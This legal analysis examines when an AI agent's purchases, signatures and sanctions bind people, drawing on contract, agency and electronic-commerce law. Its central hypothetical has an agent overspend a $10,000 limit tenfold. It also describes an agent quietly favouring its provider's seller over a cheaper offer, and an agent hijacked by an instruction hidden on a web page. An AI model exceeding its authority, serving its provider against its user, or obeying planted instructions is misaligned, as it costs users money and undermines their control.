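# Who can let an AI agent's actions bind other people

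## What it means for an AI agent's act to bind someone

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts for someone without a human approving each action. It can order stock, accept a supplier's terms, sign a lease, move money between accounts or suspend a customer. Many of its acts have no legal effect, but some bind a person, who as a result owes money, loses a claim or owns something new. Standing to bind is the power to change another person's rights or duties through an agent. It is unrelated to procedural standing, the right to bring a lawsuit. Most of the rules that govern it come from the law of contract, agency (one person acting for another) and electronic commerce, and they long predate AI agents.

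Up to four parties have a stake in the act. The user is the person or company that puts the agent to work for its own purposes, and the provider is the company that builds or hosts it. The counterparty is the party whose rights or duties the act would change. A platform, such as an online marketplace, may also be involved and set the terms on which the others deal. The user and the provider can want different things. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the provider has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the shopper's limit, and he may never learn of the cheaper offer.

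The acts fall into three kinds. An agent transacts when it orders, accepts or pays. It signs when it attaches a person's assent to a document. It sanctions when it puts someone at a disadvantage, for instance by suspending an account or charging a penalty. Unlike a sale, which both parties normally enter willingly, a sanction is usually imposed on someone who objects, so its legal basis has to come from something earlier, such as terms that person once accepted or a statute.

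### Legal power and technical ability

To bind somebody is to exercise a legal power. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave "power" its modern sense in 1913. A has a power over B when A can change B's rights or duties by something within A's control. B then has a "liability", which here means exposure to that change, not a debt or a duty to pay damages. If A has no such power, B has an immunity.

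Essert (2015) argues in *Legal Powers in Private Law* that that definition is too broad. Moving house is within a person's control and alters his rights and duties, but nobody would call it the exercise of a legal power. On Essert's narrower account, a person holds a legal power over someone else if he can change that person's legal position just by telling them he intends to. In his example, a host who invites a guest to dinner at his own home makes the visit rightful by the invitation alone, when it would otherwise be a trespass. If he instead persuades his neighbour to invite the guest to her house, her invitation gives the guest permission to enter, so the host has influence but no legal power.

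An AI agent with the right credentials can release goods from a warehouse or lock a customer out, but this doesn't settle whether anyone's legal rights have changed. Diver writes in *Legal Powers* that legal powers come from law and differ from political, physical and technological power. A permission setting determines whether an account can perform an action, while the valid use of a legal power depends on who acts, in what capacity, in what circumstances, by what formalities and towards whom. A private designer who assigns "powers" inside a system may therefore be assigning something with no legal source.

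Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Law at the Speed of AI* about the protocols that agents now use to identify themselves and connect to tools. These protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Blycha and colleagues are arguing for their own registration system, which gives them a reason to stress the gap, but they are surely right on this narrow point, because a log entry showing a valid credential is evidence of access, not of legal authority.

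A person can also have a legal power that he has no permission to use. Suppose a landowner promises one neighbour that he will never sell to another, and then sells to the other anyway. The sale takes effect because he still owned the land and had the power to sell it, but he is liable for breaking his promise. Similarly, when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, its act can still take effect even though it was not permitted.

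### Where a power to bind comes from

The most familiar source of power to bind a person is his own power to commit himself. An adult of sound mind can take on a debt, sell what he owns or promise to deliver. He can also do these things through someone else, by giving that person the power to bind him and accepting being bound by how it is used. AI systems currently have no legal personality, as the Law Commission of England and Wales notes in *AI and the Law* (2025), so an agent uses the user's power and cannot hold such a power in its own name.

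An AI agent may search and bargain far better than its user, but it has no more legal power than he could give it. Section 2304, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, allows a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) to authorise any act that he might do himself, except one that requires his personal attention. Montana has the same rule, which the Montana Legislature's *What acts agent may perform* traces to the same nineteenth-century draft code. Both provisions deal with agents in the legal sense, but the same reasoning applies to software. A man who cannot sell his neighbour's car does not gain the ability by giving the job to a program. The law of sales has a similar rule for property. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-403*, a buyer of goods acquires the title that the seller had or had power to transfer.

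Self-commitment also covers only the user's own affairs. He can promise to pay a seller, but he cannot by himself put the seller under a duty to deliver. That requires a second source of power, the seller's consent. In Hohfeld's account, the two combine when someone makes an offer, which gives the recipient the power to create obligations for both parties by accepting. Until the recipient accepts, the person who made the offer can normally withdraw it.

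A party can consent to an automated system's acts well before they happen. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted, offers clauses for business contracts. Under one clause, each side may use an automated system, and neither will challenge an act solely because no human supervised it. A marketplace could put this clause in its terms for every trader, so that two companies that had never dealt with each other would both have agreed to it in advance. According to the commentary, the parties can agree to use such systems and give up this objection, but a contract term cannot determine whether a contract is legally valid.

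The law decides whether an act is valid, and legislation is the third source of the power to bind someone. A legislature can create a power that the person bound never granted. The Massachusetts provision does this when a buyer pays for goods with a cheque that later bounces, and by then has resold them to a second buyer who paid value in good faith. The first buyer's title was voidable, meaning that the original seller could have cancelled it, but the statute still lets the first buyer pass good title to the second. The first buyer's word alone would not have been enough to do this. The original seller loses the goods. This is an exception to the rule that nobody can transfer a better title than they have, and it holds because the legislature preferred the innocent purchaser to the cheated seller.

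Public authorities have only the powers that the law gives them. Diver notes that if an authority acts outside those powers, a court can cancel the act's purported effect, and that using software to make the decision does not enlarge its powers.

### The wholesaler's order

Suppose a wholesaler sets up an AI agent to buy stock and lets it spend up to $10,000. The agent orders 5,000 units at $20 each, or $100,000 in all, and the seller's AI agent accepts the order.

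At that price the limit would have covered 500 units. Riedl and Desai mention a real household case of similar overspending, in which a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. The wholesaler example doesn't specify, among other things, whether the seller could see the limit or whether $20 was a normal price, and either fact could change the outcome.

Contract law begins with offer and acceptance. The American Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of the case law that appears in Open Casebook's *Formation*, defines an offer as a show of willingness to make a bargain that justifies the other person in thinking his assent will conclude it. The order for 5,000 units fits that definition, and the seller's reply looks like the assent. The Uniform Commercial Code, which American states enact as statute, is even more relaxed about sales of goods, allowing the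 parties to make a contract in any manner sufficient to show agreement, including by conduct.

Under the ordinary rule, it does not help the wholesaler much that he never meant to buy 5,000 units. The UK Supreme Court restated the objective test in *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG* (2010), a dispute over work that began before the parties had signed their formal contract. Whether a contract exists depends on what the parties communicated by words or conduct, not on their subjective state of mind. Those communications must lead objectively to the conclusion that the parties intended legal relations and had agreed the essential terms.

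An older American case shows that this test can bind someone who did not intend to agree. Embry worked for a St. Louis dry-goods firm under a contract that expired in December 1903. Eight days later he told the firm's president, McKittrick, that he would quit unless he got another year. By Embry's account, McKittrick answered, "Go ahead, you're all right; get your men out," and told him not to worry. The firm dismissed him the following March. McKittrick disputed Embry's account, and the trial judge told the jury that there was a contract only if both men had intended one. The appeal court, whose 1907 opinion Open Casebook reprints, held that the judge was wrong. If a reasonable man would have taken McKittrick's words as a promise of employment, and Embry did take them that way, the firm had hired him, whatever McKittrick intended. The opinion also quotes an English judge, Baron Bramwell,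 who went further and said that where one man says he will buy and another says he will sell, there is a sale even "if neither had the intention".

Bramwell's remark applies well to two computer programs. Under an objective test, a court looks at the messages, and a reasonable trader who read these would see a sale of 5,000 units at $20. If a contract needed two minds to meet at the moment of agreement, the wholesaler's order would fail.

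The test does not fit the wholesaler's case perfectly, though. It interprets a person's words and assumes that they are his. Nobody doubted that McKittrick was speaking for the firm, but the wholesaler may say that the order was never his statement. Embry also actually believed that he had a job, whereas no human on the seller's side believed anything about the order when the seller's agent accepted it. A court could instead ask what a reasonable seller would have understood, but that would extend the rule in Embry's case beyond its facts.

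The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written a Model Law on Automated Contracting that states can choose to enact. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that contracts are formed by expressions of will that the parties communicate to each other, and acknowledges that with AI techniques it may be hard to trace a system's output to the will of a particular party.

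### Five questions about one act

"Is the order binding?" is really several questions, and they can have different answers.

Recognition comes first because it concerns whether an act by software can have legal effect at all. Article 5 of the Model Law forbids a court to deny validity to a contract solely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in its formation. A court could still find the wholesaler's order invalid on any other ground. For example, a sale of illegal goods would be no more valid for having been made through two agents.

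Attribution determines whether the order was the act of the wholesaler or of the provider of his agent. Under the rules, the answer depends mainly on who was using the system. UNCITRAL's separate article on attribution leaves it to other law to determine the legal consequences. So even if the order is the wholesaler's act, other law may require more before he is bound by it.

Whether an agent kept within its authority depends on what the user permitted, and users rarely spell that out completely. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a person tells a human agent to send a document by overnight mail, spending up to $100, so that it arrives by 10 a.m. One service costs $95 and another $75. The agent may reasonably choose the more expensive one if it seems more reliable, even though nobody told him to. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority. The wholesaler's agent exceeded its authority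 by $90,000, and no theory of implied permission seems likely to cover that. As with the landowner who broke his promise, the excess alone does not show that the sale failed. The Model Law has no article on authority, so a court would have to look elsewhere for the answer.

Diver distinguishes a void act, which never had legal effect, from a voidable one, which has effect but can be cancelled by a court. People may behave for months as though a void contract were valid. The difference matters when goods are resold. If the wholesaler's purchase is merely voidable and he has already resold some units to a customer who paid in good faith, the Massachusetts rule lets the customer keep them, even if a court later cancels the first sale.

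Who pays for any harm is a separate question. According to Riedl and Desai, a human agent who spends $150 against a limit of $100 must pay the extra $50 himself, and that prospect helps keep him within the limit. Software has no money and can't be deterred by the threat of a judgment, so the wholesaler, the seller or the provider must bear the cost of the extra 4,500 units. A wholesaler who has to pay the seller in full might still recover part of the money from the provider, if their contract or the provider's fault allows it.

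## Whose act it is when software acts alone

When the seller demands payment for 5,000 units, the wholesaler may reply that nobody at his company placed the order. He could mean that a contract needs a person on each side at the moment of agreement. Rules of recognition address that argument by allowing software to form a contract without human supervision. Or he could dispute attribution, accepting that software can make contracts but arguing that this order was the act of the program or the provider rather than his own.

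### Contracts that no human reviewed

In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has enacted. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Despite its name, an electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The drafters' official comment calls it a tool of the person who uses it.

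*Section 14*, the Massachusetts General Court's version of the uniform text, allows two electronic agents to form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. It also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with an individual, for instance when a shopper clicks a button that he is free not to click and has reason to know will complete the purchase. Under the same section, ordinary contract law determines the terms.

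According to the official comment, the intention that a contract requires comes from the programming and use of the machine. The wholesaler therefore supplied that intention when he set the agent to buy stock, even though he made no decision on the day of the order. But section 14 provides only that a contract *may* be formed this way. Other rules determine whether these two agents exchanged a real offer and acceptance, whose agents they were, and whether a mistake undoes the sale.

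The drafters of 1999 assumed in their comment that software works within preset instructions, but they also foresaw programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and left courts free to read the definition accordingly. Kern (2026), who asks whether AI can make binding declarations for a business, finds that UNCITRAL's older instruments do not address autonomous action by AI. That is a reasonable criticism of the older texts, but it is a weaker argument against applying them, at least in the American case, because the definition of an electronic agent depends on the absence of human review and does not require predictable output, so an AI buying agent fits it easily.

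Congress followed in June 2000 with the E-SIGN Act, codified as the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. Under section 7001(h), a court may not deny effect to a contract solely because electronic agents took part in forming, creating or delivering it. The Act's definition of an electronic agent is nearly the same as the states', but it adds the words "at the time of the action or response" to the requirement that the program act without review by an individual. So a buyer who approved the agent's settings last week, or who reviews its orders every Friday, is still using an electronic agent.

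The federal rule applies only so long as the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", a phrase E-SIGN does not define. If a fraudster ran a purchasing program in the wholesaler's name, the seller would first have to show under other law, mostly state law, that the program's act was the wholesaler's. Only then would E-SIGN stop the wholesaler from objecting that a program made the contract. Section 7002 also lets a state that has adopted the uniform act in its official form apply that act in place of the federal rule.

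The United Nations Electronic Communications Convention, adopted in 2005, covers only contracts between parties whose places of business are in different states. Under Article 12, a contract between two automated systems, or between a system and a person, is not invalid merely because no human reviewed each step or the resulting contract. The Convention has no rule on attribution, because its drafters did not carry over the one UNCITRAL wrote in 1996.

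The Convention has few members. It was in force in 18 states when UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, and El Salvador, Iran and Thailand joined in 2025. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom is a party. But a country can adopt the rule without joining, as Australia did in section 15C of its federal *Electronic Transactions Act 1999*.

Article 5 of the Model Law protects contracts, as the Convention does, but also single actions taken while a contract is being formed or performed. UNCITRAL's examples are an insurer's system that rejects a claim and a system that sets the time or place of delivery under a contract of sale. Performance includes ending the contract and exercising remedies that the parties agreed on. A marketplace that lets software close a trader's account under its terms could therefore rely on article 5 if the trader objects that no employee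 made the decision, but it would still have to show that the terms allowed the closure.

Article 1 of the Model Law also explicitly covers automated systems that are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. A system supervised by a human still meets the definition if it can act without that person's review. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to imply that software has a will of its own.

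States disagreed about contracts that a system performs but did not form, such as a sale agreed by two people and carried out by code. Some wanted a rule confirming that such contracts are valid. Others feared the rule would imply that the contracts had been invalid without it. UNCITRAL put the paragraph containing the rule in square brackets, and each state may choose whether to adopt it. Article 6 covers contracts whose terms are written in code.

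If the wholesaler and the seller had already agreed that a manager must approve any order above $50,000, the seller could not use article 5 to avoid that requirement. Article 5 also does not override statutes that restrict automated decisions or protect consumers.

### Attribution in American law

Under section 9 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. This is close to circular on its own, but the official comment explains that a person's acts include those of the person's human and electronic agents. It adds that the section is meant to prevent anyone from attributing a record to a machine instead of to the person operating or programming it.

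In three of the comment's examples, a purchase order is the act of the person named on it. In the first, the person types his own name, and in the second, an employee types it with that person's authority. In the third, a computer programmed to buy goods when it receives certain inventory information issues the order with the person's name on it. This last example closely resembles the wholesaler's case, but the comment describes a computer ordering "within particular parameters", and the wholesaler's agent went outside its own.

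The comment also doesn't distinguish a program's operator from its programmer, who are now usually separate parties. In 1999 a company that automated its purchasing often wrote the program itself or paid a contractor to write it, so it made little difference whether the program's acts were legally the operator's or the programmer's. Today one company builds the model, another may host the agent, and a third uses it. Section 9 has no test for choosing among them.

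Under Section 9, a seller can prove in any manner that an order was the wholesaler's act, for example by showing that a security procedure worked. Login records and a valid credential are good evidence that the order came from the wholesaler's account, but the wholesaler can respond with evidence that an intruder had taken over the account. The order's legal effect then depends on the circumstances in which it was made, any agreement between the parties and the rest of the law.

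Australia's statute ties attribution more closely to authority. Unless the parties agree otherwise, section 15 binds the apparent sender of an electronic communication only if he sent it or someone sent it with his authority. A wholesaler in Melbourne could argue that nobody authorised a $100,000 order his software placed. The seller would answer that software is a tool, so the wholesaler sent the message himself and authority is irrelevant. The section was written with people misusing other people's names in mind, and its wording could support either side.

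### Article 7 of the Model Law

Article 13 of UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce treats a message as the sender's if it came from a system programmed "by, or on behalf of" the sender to operate automatically. The rest of the article is mostly about impostors, and in some cases it lets the recipient rely on a message that the apparent sender never sent. Few states enacted those parts.

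The reference to programming fits badly with an agent that thousands of businesses rent from the same provider. It is unclear whether the provider programmed the agent on behalf of the wholesaler, who had never heard of the provider at the time. Article 7 of the 2024 Model Law avoids that problem because its test is who uses the system. UNCITRAL explains that the drafters now assume parties will use systems that third parties operate and that the parties themselves can only partly control.

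If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure takes priority. It may be in a framework contract or in the rules of a marketplace that both have accepted. For example, a marketplace's rules might treat every order carrying a trader's digital key as that trader's order. The procedure can cover the messages that formed the contract as well as later ones. But it applies only "as between the parties", so two traders could not use it to make an outsider responsible for an order.

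Without such an agreement, article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". This applies whether or not a contract was ever formed. The test is objective and aims at the person with the strongest link to the action. UNCITRAL lists five factors that may help a court to find that person:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
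- who obtained the benefit or value of the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usages and the parties' established practices.

The Guide's list of factors is open-ended and does not rank them. That will cause little trouble when a company rents an agent to buy supplies, because nearly every factor points to that company. The list is less helpful when a marketplace deploys the agent, sets most of its parameters and takes a commission, while the trader chooses and receives the goods. A court could reasonably give more weight to the trader's choice, but the Guide does not require it to.

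The user does not have to know about each operation, and a court does not have to find out what he was thinking when he started the system. The drafters considered a separate rule on state of mind, since contract law sometimes depends on what a party intended or knew. One suggestion was to infer it from the design of the system and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. They left the rule out because national laws differ so much on the subject, and judges will have to work out the answer case by case.

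An unexpected result does not by itself prevent an act from being attributed to the user. If it did, a user could disown any act he had not foreseen, and the other party would bear the risk of software it had not chosen and could not inspect. A surprised user must rely instead on the law of mistake, the rules excusing non-performance or, where a state has enacted it, an optional article 8 on unexpected actions.

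Article 7 leaves liability to other law, although UNCITRAL acknowledges that attribution will usually be a preliminary step towards establishing it. The article also does not change the law of agency. If the person using the system is an employee or a broker acting for someone else, a court would attribute the order to that person under article 7 and then apply agency law to decide whether it binds the principal.

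Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise. If a trader must give certain information before a sale and its agent fails to do so, the trader is in breach, just as if a salesman had forgotten. The same applies to a failure to perform a contract. The drafters earlier considered making the system's operator responsible for the system's compliance with the law, but dropped the idea as they shifted their focus from operators, who may be third parties, to the parties making the contract.

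### Whether any country has enacted the Model Law

UNCITRAL's published records show no enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting by any country. In its review of 2025, UNCITRAL (2026) counted six enactments of its model laws, all of older texts on electronic commerce, electronic transferable records and cross-border insolvency. UNCITRAL's (2026) status overview of 1 September 2026 has columns for model laws up to 2022 but none for this one. UNCITRAL would probably have included the law if states had begun to adopt it, but the missing column does not prove that none has.

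Some states may adopt its rules through the Model Law on Digital Trade, which the Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries, approved in September 2025. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes it as a way for members to adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including the one on automated contracting, through a single statute. The article also gives a reason for caution, which is that Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, from 1996.

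UNCITRAL is trying to combine its texts on electronic commerce into one. In a draft of May 2026, the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2026) suggested that article 7 could also become the default rule for messages that automated systems generate outside contracts. The draft covers commercial activities and trade-related services, so the rule might then apply to a customs declaration that an AI agent files for an importer. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), written by observers from a Russian research centre, reports that governments that summer supported further work on the draft and told the secretariat to cooperate with the European Law Institute on model contract terms for automated contracting. Such terms would matter because, under article 7, a procedure agreed by the parties takes priority over the default rule.

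For now, the Model Law is mainly a careful statement of what a court might decide under its own law, and courts were deciding such cases long before it was drafted.

### Two companies that blamed their computers

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a motorist let his car insurance lapse and then had an accident. When he paid the premium afterwards, State Farm's computer issued a notice reinstating the policy from a time before the accident. State Farm said that this was a computer error and that holding the company to it would show a distaste for modern business practices.

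The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held State Farm to the reinstatement. It reasoned that a computer works only with the information and directions that people give it, and wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm's employees and agents had the facts they needed to decide whether to renew the policy. The company waived its right to rely on the lapse by reinstating the policy anyway.

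The result is easy to accept, but the reasoning is harder to extend to AI agents. The court could blame the reinstatement on oversights by identifiable people at State Farm. An AI agent can produce a bad order even when its user gave sensible instructions and nobody wrote code telling it to buy that quantity. If attribution depended on finding a human error, some orders would be attributable to no one. Section 9 and article 7 lead to the same result as *Bockhorst* without requiring an error, because they base attribution on a person's use of the tool.

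Air Canada made a bolder argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused. Its actual policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

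Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

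The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare. With interest and fees the total was C$812.02.

The tribunal decided *Moffatt* as a case of negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort, though commentators sometimes cite it as a case in which a chatbot bound a company to a promise. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and had caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on it. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract or changed the terms of one. Had Moffatt read the chatbot's answer and stayed at home, he would have had no loss to claim for, whereas a party to a contract can hold the other side to a promise without having lost anything by relying on it.

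The case is still good evidence on attribution, because the tribunal had to treat the chatbot's words as Air Canada's before it could find the airline negligent. Its authority is limited, however, since the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the airline's defence was weak. Air Canada referred to its contractual terms but did not put the relevant part in evidence.

In two defamation cases decided in 2025, the dispute was also about whether a company must answer for its chatbot's statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of the warnings about errors and because the journalist had not believed the claim. In September, the Hamburg Regional Court granted an interim injunction against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding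 of Campact, a German campaign group. The court treated xAI as responsible for the statement, which appeared on Grok's own public account.

Neither ruling decides whether a chatbot can conclude a contract. Together with *Moffatt*, they suggest that a company will do better by disputing reliance or fault than by arguing that its software was responsible for its own statements. If a seller's agent displays a clear warning that its quotations need confirmation, the seller has a fair argument that no reasonable buyer would take one as a final offer.

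### The wholesaler's order again

The wholesaler's complaint that no human placed the order fails under all of these texts. If he and the seller are in Massachusetts, section 14 allows their two electronic agents to form a contract even though nobody at either company saw the quantity or the price. Article 5 of the Model Law would produce the same result in a country that had enacted it. The seller's own agent took the order, so this case does not raise the question of whether a seller's website must deal with AI agents at all, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent does.

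The order would also be attributed to him. Under section 9 the agent is his tool, and a record showing that the order came from his account would normally be enough to prove it was his. Article 7 supports attribution too, because he deployed the system, he set its spending limit, and the goods would go to his warehouse. The contract is a purchase of stock by a company that trades in stock. If he has used the agent to buy from this seller before, those purchases would support the same conclusion.

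His best argument rests on the phrase "for that purpose". He could argue that he used the agent to buy up to $10,000 of stock, never to place a $100,000 order. But on that reading, no order outside a user's instructions would be the user's, and the rule on unexpected outcomes would rarely apply. The Guide's statement that a user need not know of individual operations also counts against it. His purpose is more naturally described as buying stock, which the agent did.

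The provider is a less likely candidate. It built the software and may earn a commission on each sale, which carries some weight under the factors of control and benefit. But it did not want 5,000 units and would not receive them. Article 7 does not affect any claim the wholesaler has against the provider. The answer would change if one of the provider's engineers had placed the order while testing the system on the wholesaler's account, because the provider would then have been using the agent for its own purpose.

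Attribution is harder when someone hijacks the agent. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction on a web page, and the wholesaler's agent reads it and orders ten times too much. The stranger arguably used the system for that purpose, but the wholesaler deployed it and was going to receive the goods. UNCITRAL mentions interference by third parties among the causes of unexpected actions under article 8, which applies only to actions already attributed to a party. This suggests that the drafters expected some hijacked orders to remain the user's. In the United States, a court would have to decide under section 9 whether the order was still the wholesaler's act, and the official comment offers little guidance on tools that strangers can instruct.

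The same rules apply to the seller. Its agent accepted the order, so the acceptance is the seller's act. If the price of the goods doubled overnight, the seller could not refuse to deliver by arguing that no salesman had agreed. Each agent's message therefore counts as its company's own, but neither section 9 nor article 7 settles whether the wholesaler's $10,000 limit stops his message from binding him.

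## How far the agent's authority reaches

If the wholesaler had given a human buyer the same $10,000 limit, agency law would determine whether the $100,000 order bound the wholesaler. A principal must honour a contract if his agent had actual or apparent authority to make it, or if the principal ratified it afterwards. Software is not legally an agent, so writers disagree about whether a user's limit should count when an AI agent exceeds it.

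### How a human agent binds a principal

Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, so the agent owes the principal loyalty. This relationship arises when the principal shows that he wants the agent to act on his behalf and subject to his control, and the agent agrees. The Restatement is not a statute.

An agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants him to act that way. This includes implied authority to take steps the principal never mentioned. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that a principal who grants wide discretion is bound by the agent's reasonable choices, even if he regrets granting it. A human buyer who knew of the $10,000 limit would have no actual authority for the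 wholesaler's order.

Apparent authority protects a person who deals with an agent. It exists when that person reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances are not enough. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* contrasts two cases that show how much depends on the principal's conduct.

In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. The company's agent was allowed to offer only fees that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised the singers unconditional fees. The court held the company to his promise because such fees were standard for recitals and the singers didn't know about the restriction.

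The railway company CSX lost a case against Recovery Express in 2006. CSX had sold scrap railcars to Albert Arillotta, whose cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and it sued Recovery Express because his email address carried that company's domain name. Arillotta had no position there. The court held that giving someone an email address shows some connection with him, but does not reasonably suggest that he has authority to buy railcars for the company.

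Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If the wholesaler dismisses his buyer on Monday, a regular supplier who has heard nothing may still be able to enforce an order the buyer places on Tuesday. The Restatement also covers agents who do not reveal that they are acting for anyone. The hidden principal cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would have expected if he had known about the principal.

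A principal can ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, through words or conduct. The law then treats the act as authorised from the start. The principal must know the material facts and cannot ratify only part of the transaction.

### Why a program cannot be an agent

Comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement limits the roles of principal and agent to persons, meaning those who can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan 2021) discusses the Restatement's example of a parent who lets a child use the internet to buy things. The child can make a contract that binds the parent, even though the child is too young to be bound by one. The computer is not the parent's agent, because it is not a person.

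DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user faces the same consequences as when any other instrument malfunctions. An employer is sometimes not liable for the wrongs of an employee who goes off on his own business, but the user cannot compare the program to such an employee.

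The requirement that a legal agent be a person excludes the program, but not the company that runs it. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, argue that a provider operating a shopping agent may be its customer's legal agent, and they have found providers whose terms of service already describe the relationship that way. The ordinary rules of authority would then apply directly to the provider. It would owe the customer loyalty, and a seller might be able to sue it for claiming authority it did not have. The argument is weaker for a wholesaler who rents software and configures it himself, because the provider has not obviously agreed to act for him or under his control.

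### Software as a tool

On the strictest version of the tool view, a user is bound by everything his software does. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, point out that this is harsher than the rule for human agents, because it covers acts the user neither intended nor predicted. The strict view does provide certainty, and it spares the seller the risk of software he did not choose. Seng and Tan favour treating software as an extension of the user's own acts because they think this resolves the contract problems without creating a new kind of legal agent.

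Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, reports that the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping agent as its users' tool in August 2026. But that dispute was about access to Amazon's computers, and the court did not decide whether a user must pay for an order he had forbidden.

If the wholesaler's agent is a tool, the wholesaler owes the seller $100,000, because his limit is a private setting on his own equipment and the seller received an order that looked like any other.

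Chopra and White object that it would be unjust and economically inefficient to hold users liable for all of their agents' erratic behaviour. It is also odd that the wholesaler could lose the protection of his limit just by giving the job to a program instead of an employee. But the tool view need not be this strict. A seller who knows that a faulty fax machine added a zero to an order cannot enforce the larger quantity. DeMott's comparison with other instruments fits this milder version better, because a court can still ask what a reasonable seller would have understood.

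### Authority by analogy

Chopra and White also consider treating a program as a legal agent without making it a legal person. They cite Roman slaves, who had no legal personality but could make contracts for their masters. A program would have authority to make the contracts it had permission and the means to make. Anything it did outside its actual or apparent authority would not bind the user. In this early paper, they expected the view of programs as tools to survive for some time, on grounds of convenience and justice. In a later article, they preferred a limited form of legal agency, according to the abstract reproduced in Blackman's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2012).

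*Algorithmic Contracts* (Scholz, 2017) proposes treating some algorithms as "constructive agents" when they do the work of a human agent in forming a contract. The company using the algorithm would be bound because it had authorised or ratified the result.

Delegating a purchase to an AI agent looks a lot like delegating it to an employee, and agency law already has rules for employees who overspend. The wholesaler's agent had no actual authority for the order, so the seller would have to prove apparent authority. If the wholesaler had registered the agent on a marketplace as his purchasing system and had paid for earlier orders of this size, the seller would have a strong case. If this was the first order from an unfamiliar agent with a company email address, the railcar case suggests that the seller should have asked someone whether the agent was authorized.

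Desai and Riedl think agency law is useful only as a guide to what can go wrong. It presumes that the agent has consented to the relationship, which software cannot do. Seng and Tan add that even a child must understand enough to consent to acting for someone else. Desai and Riedl also worry that calling software an agent will lead to legal personhood for it, which companies could use as a shield against liability.

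These objections are persuasive against calling the program an agent, but less persuasive against borrowing the rules on the limits of an agent's authority. A court could ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have believed, without pretending that the program believed anything. The seller's remedy is a harder problem, because a seller misled by a human agent can sue him for claiming authority he lacked, but a program has no money to pay damages. Chopra and White reply that such claims are not particularly important in practice, but a seller who had already shipped $100,000 of goods would still need a remedy.

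The tool and authority views differ most when the AI agent tells the seller that it may spend $100,000. A human buyer cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have it, and by analogy neither can software. But if the software is a tool, its message is the wholesaler's own statement, and the seller can rely on it.

### An objective standard for users

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should judge people who use AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company might otherwise escape responsibility by using software in place of staff. Subjective tests, they argue, mainly protect human liberty, for instance by making people less afraid to speak, and a program has no liberty to protect. They apply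 this to contracts in one sentence, writing that a principal may not object that he did not know what his AI agent was doing.

On this view, the wholesaler owes $100,000 if a reasonable seller would have understood the order as genuine.

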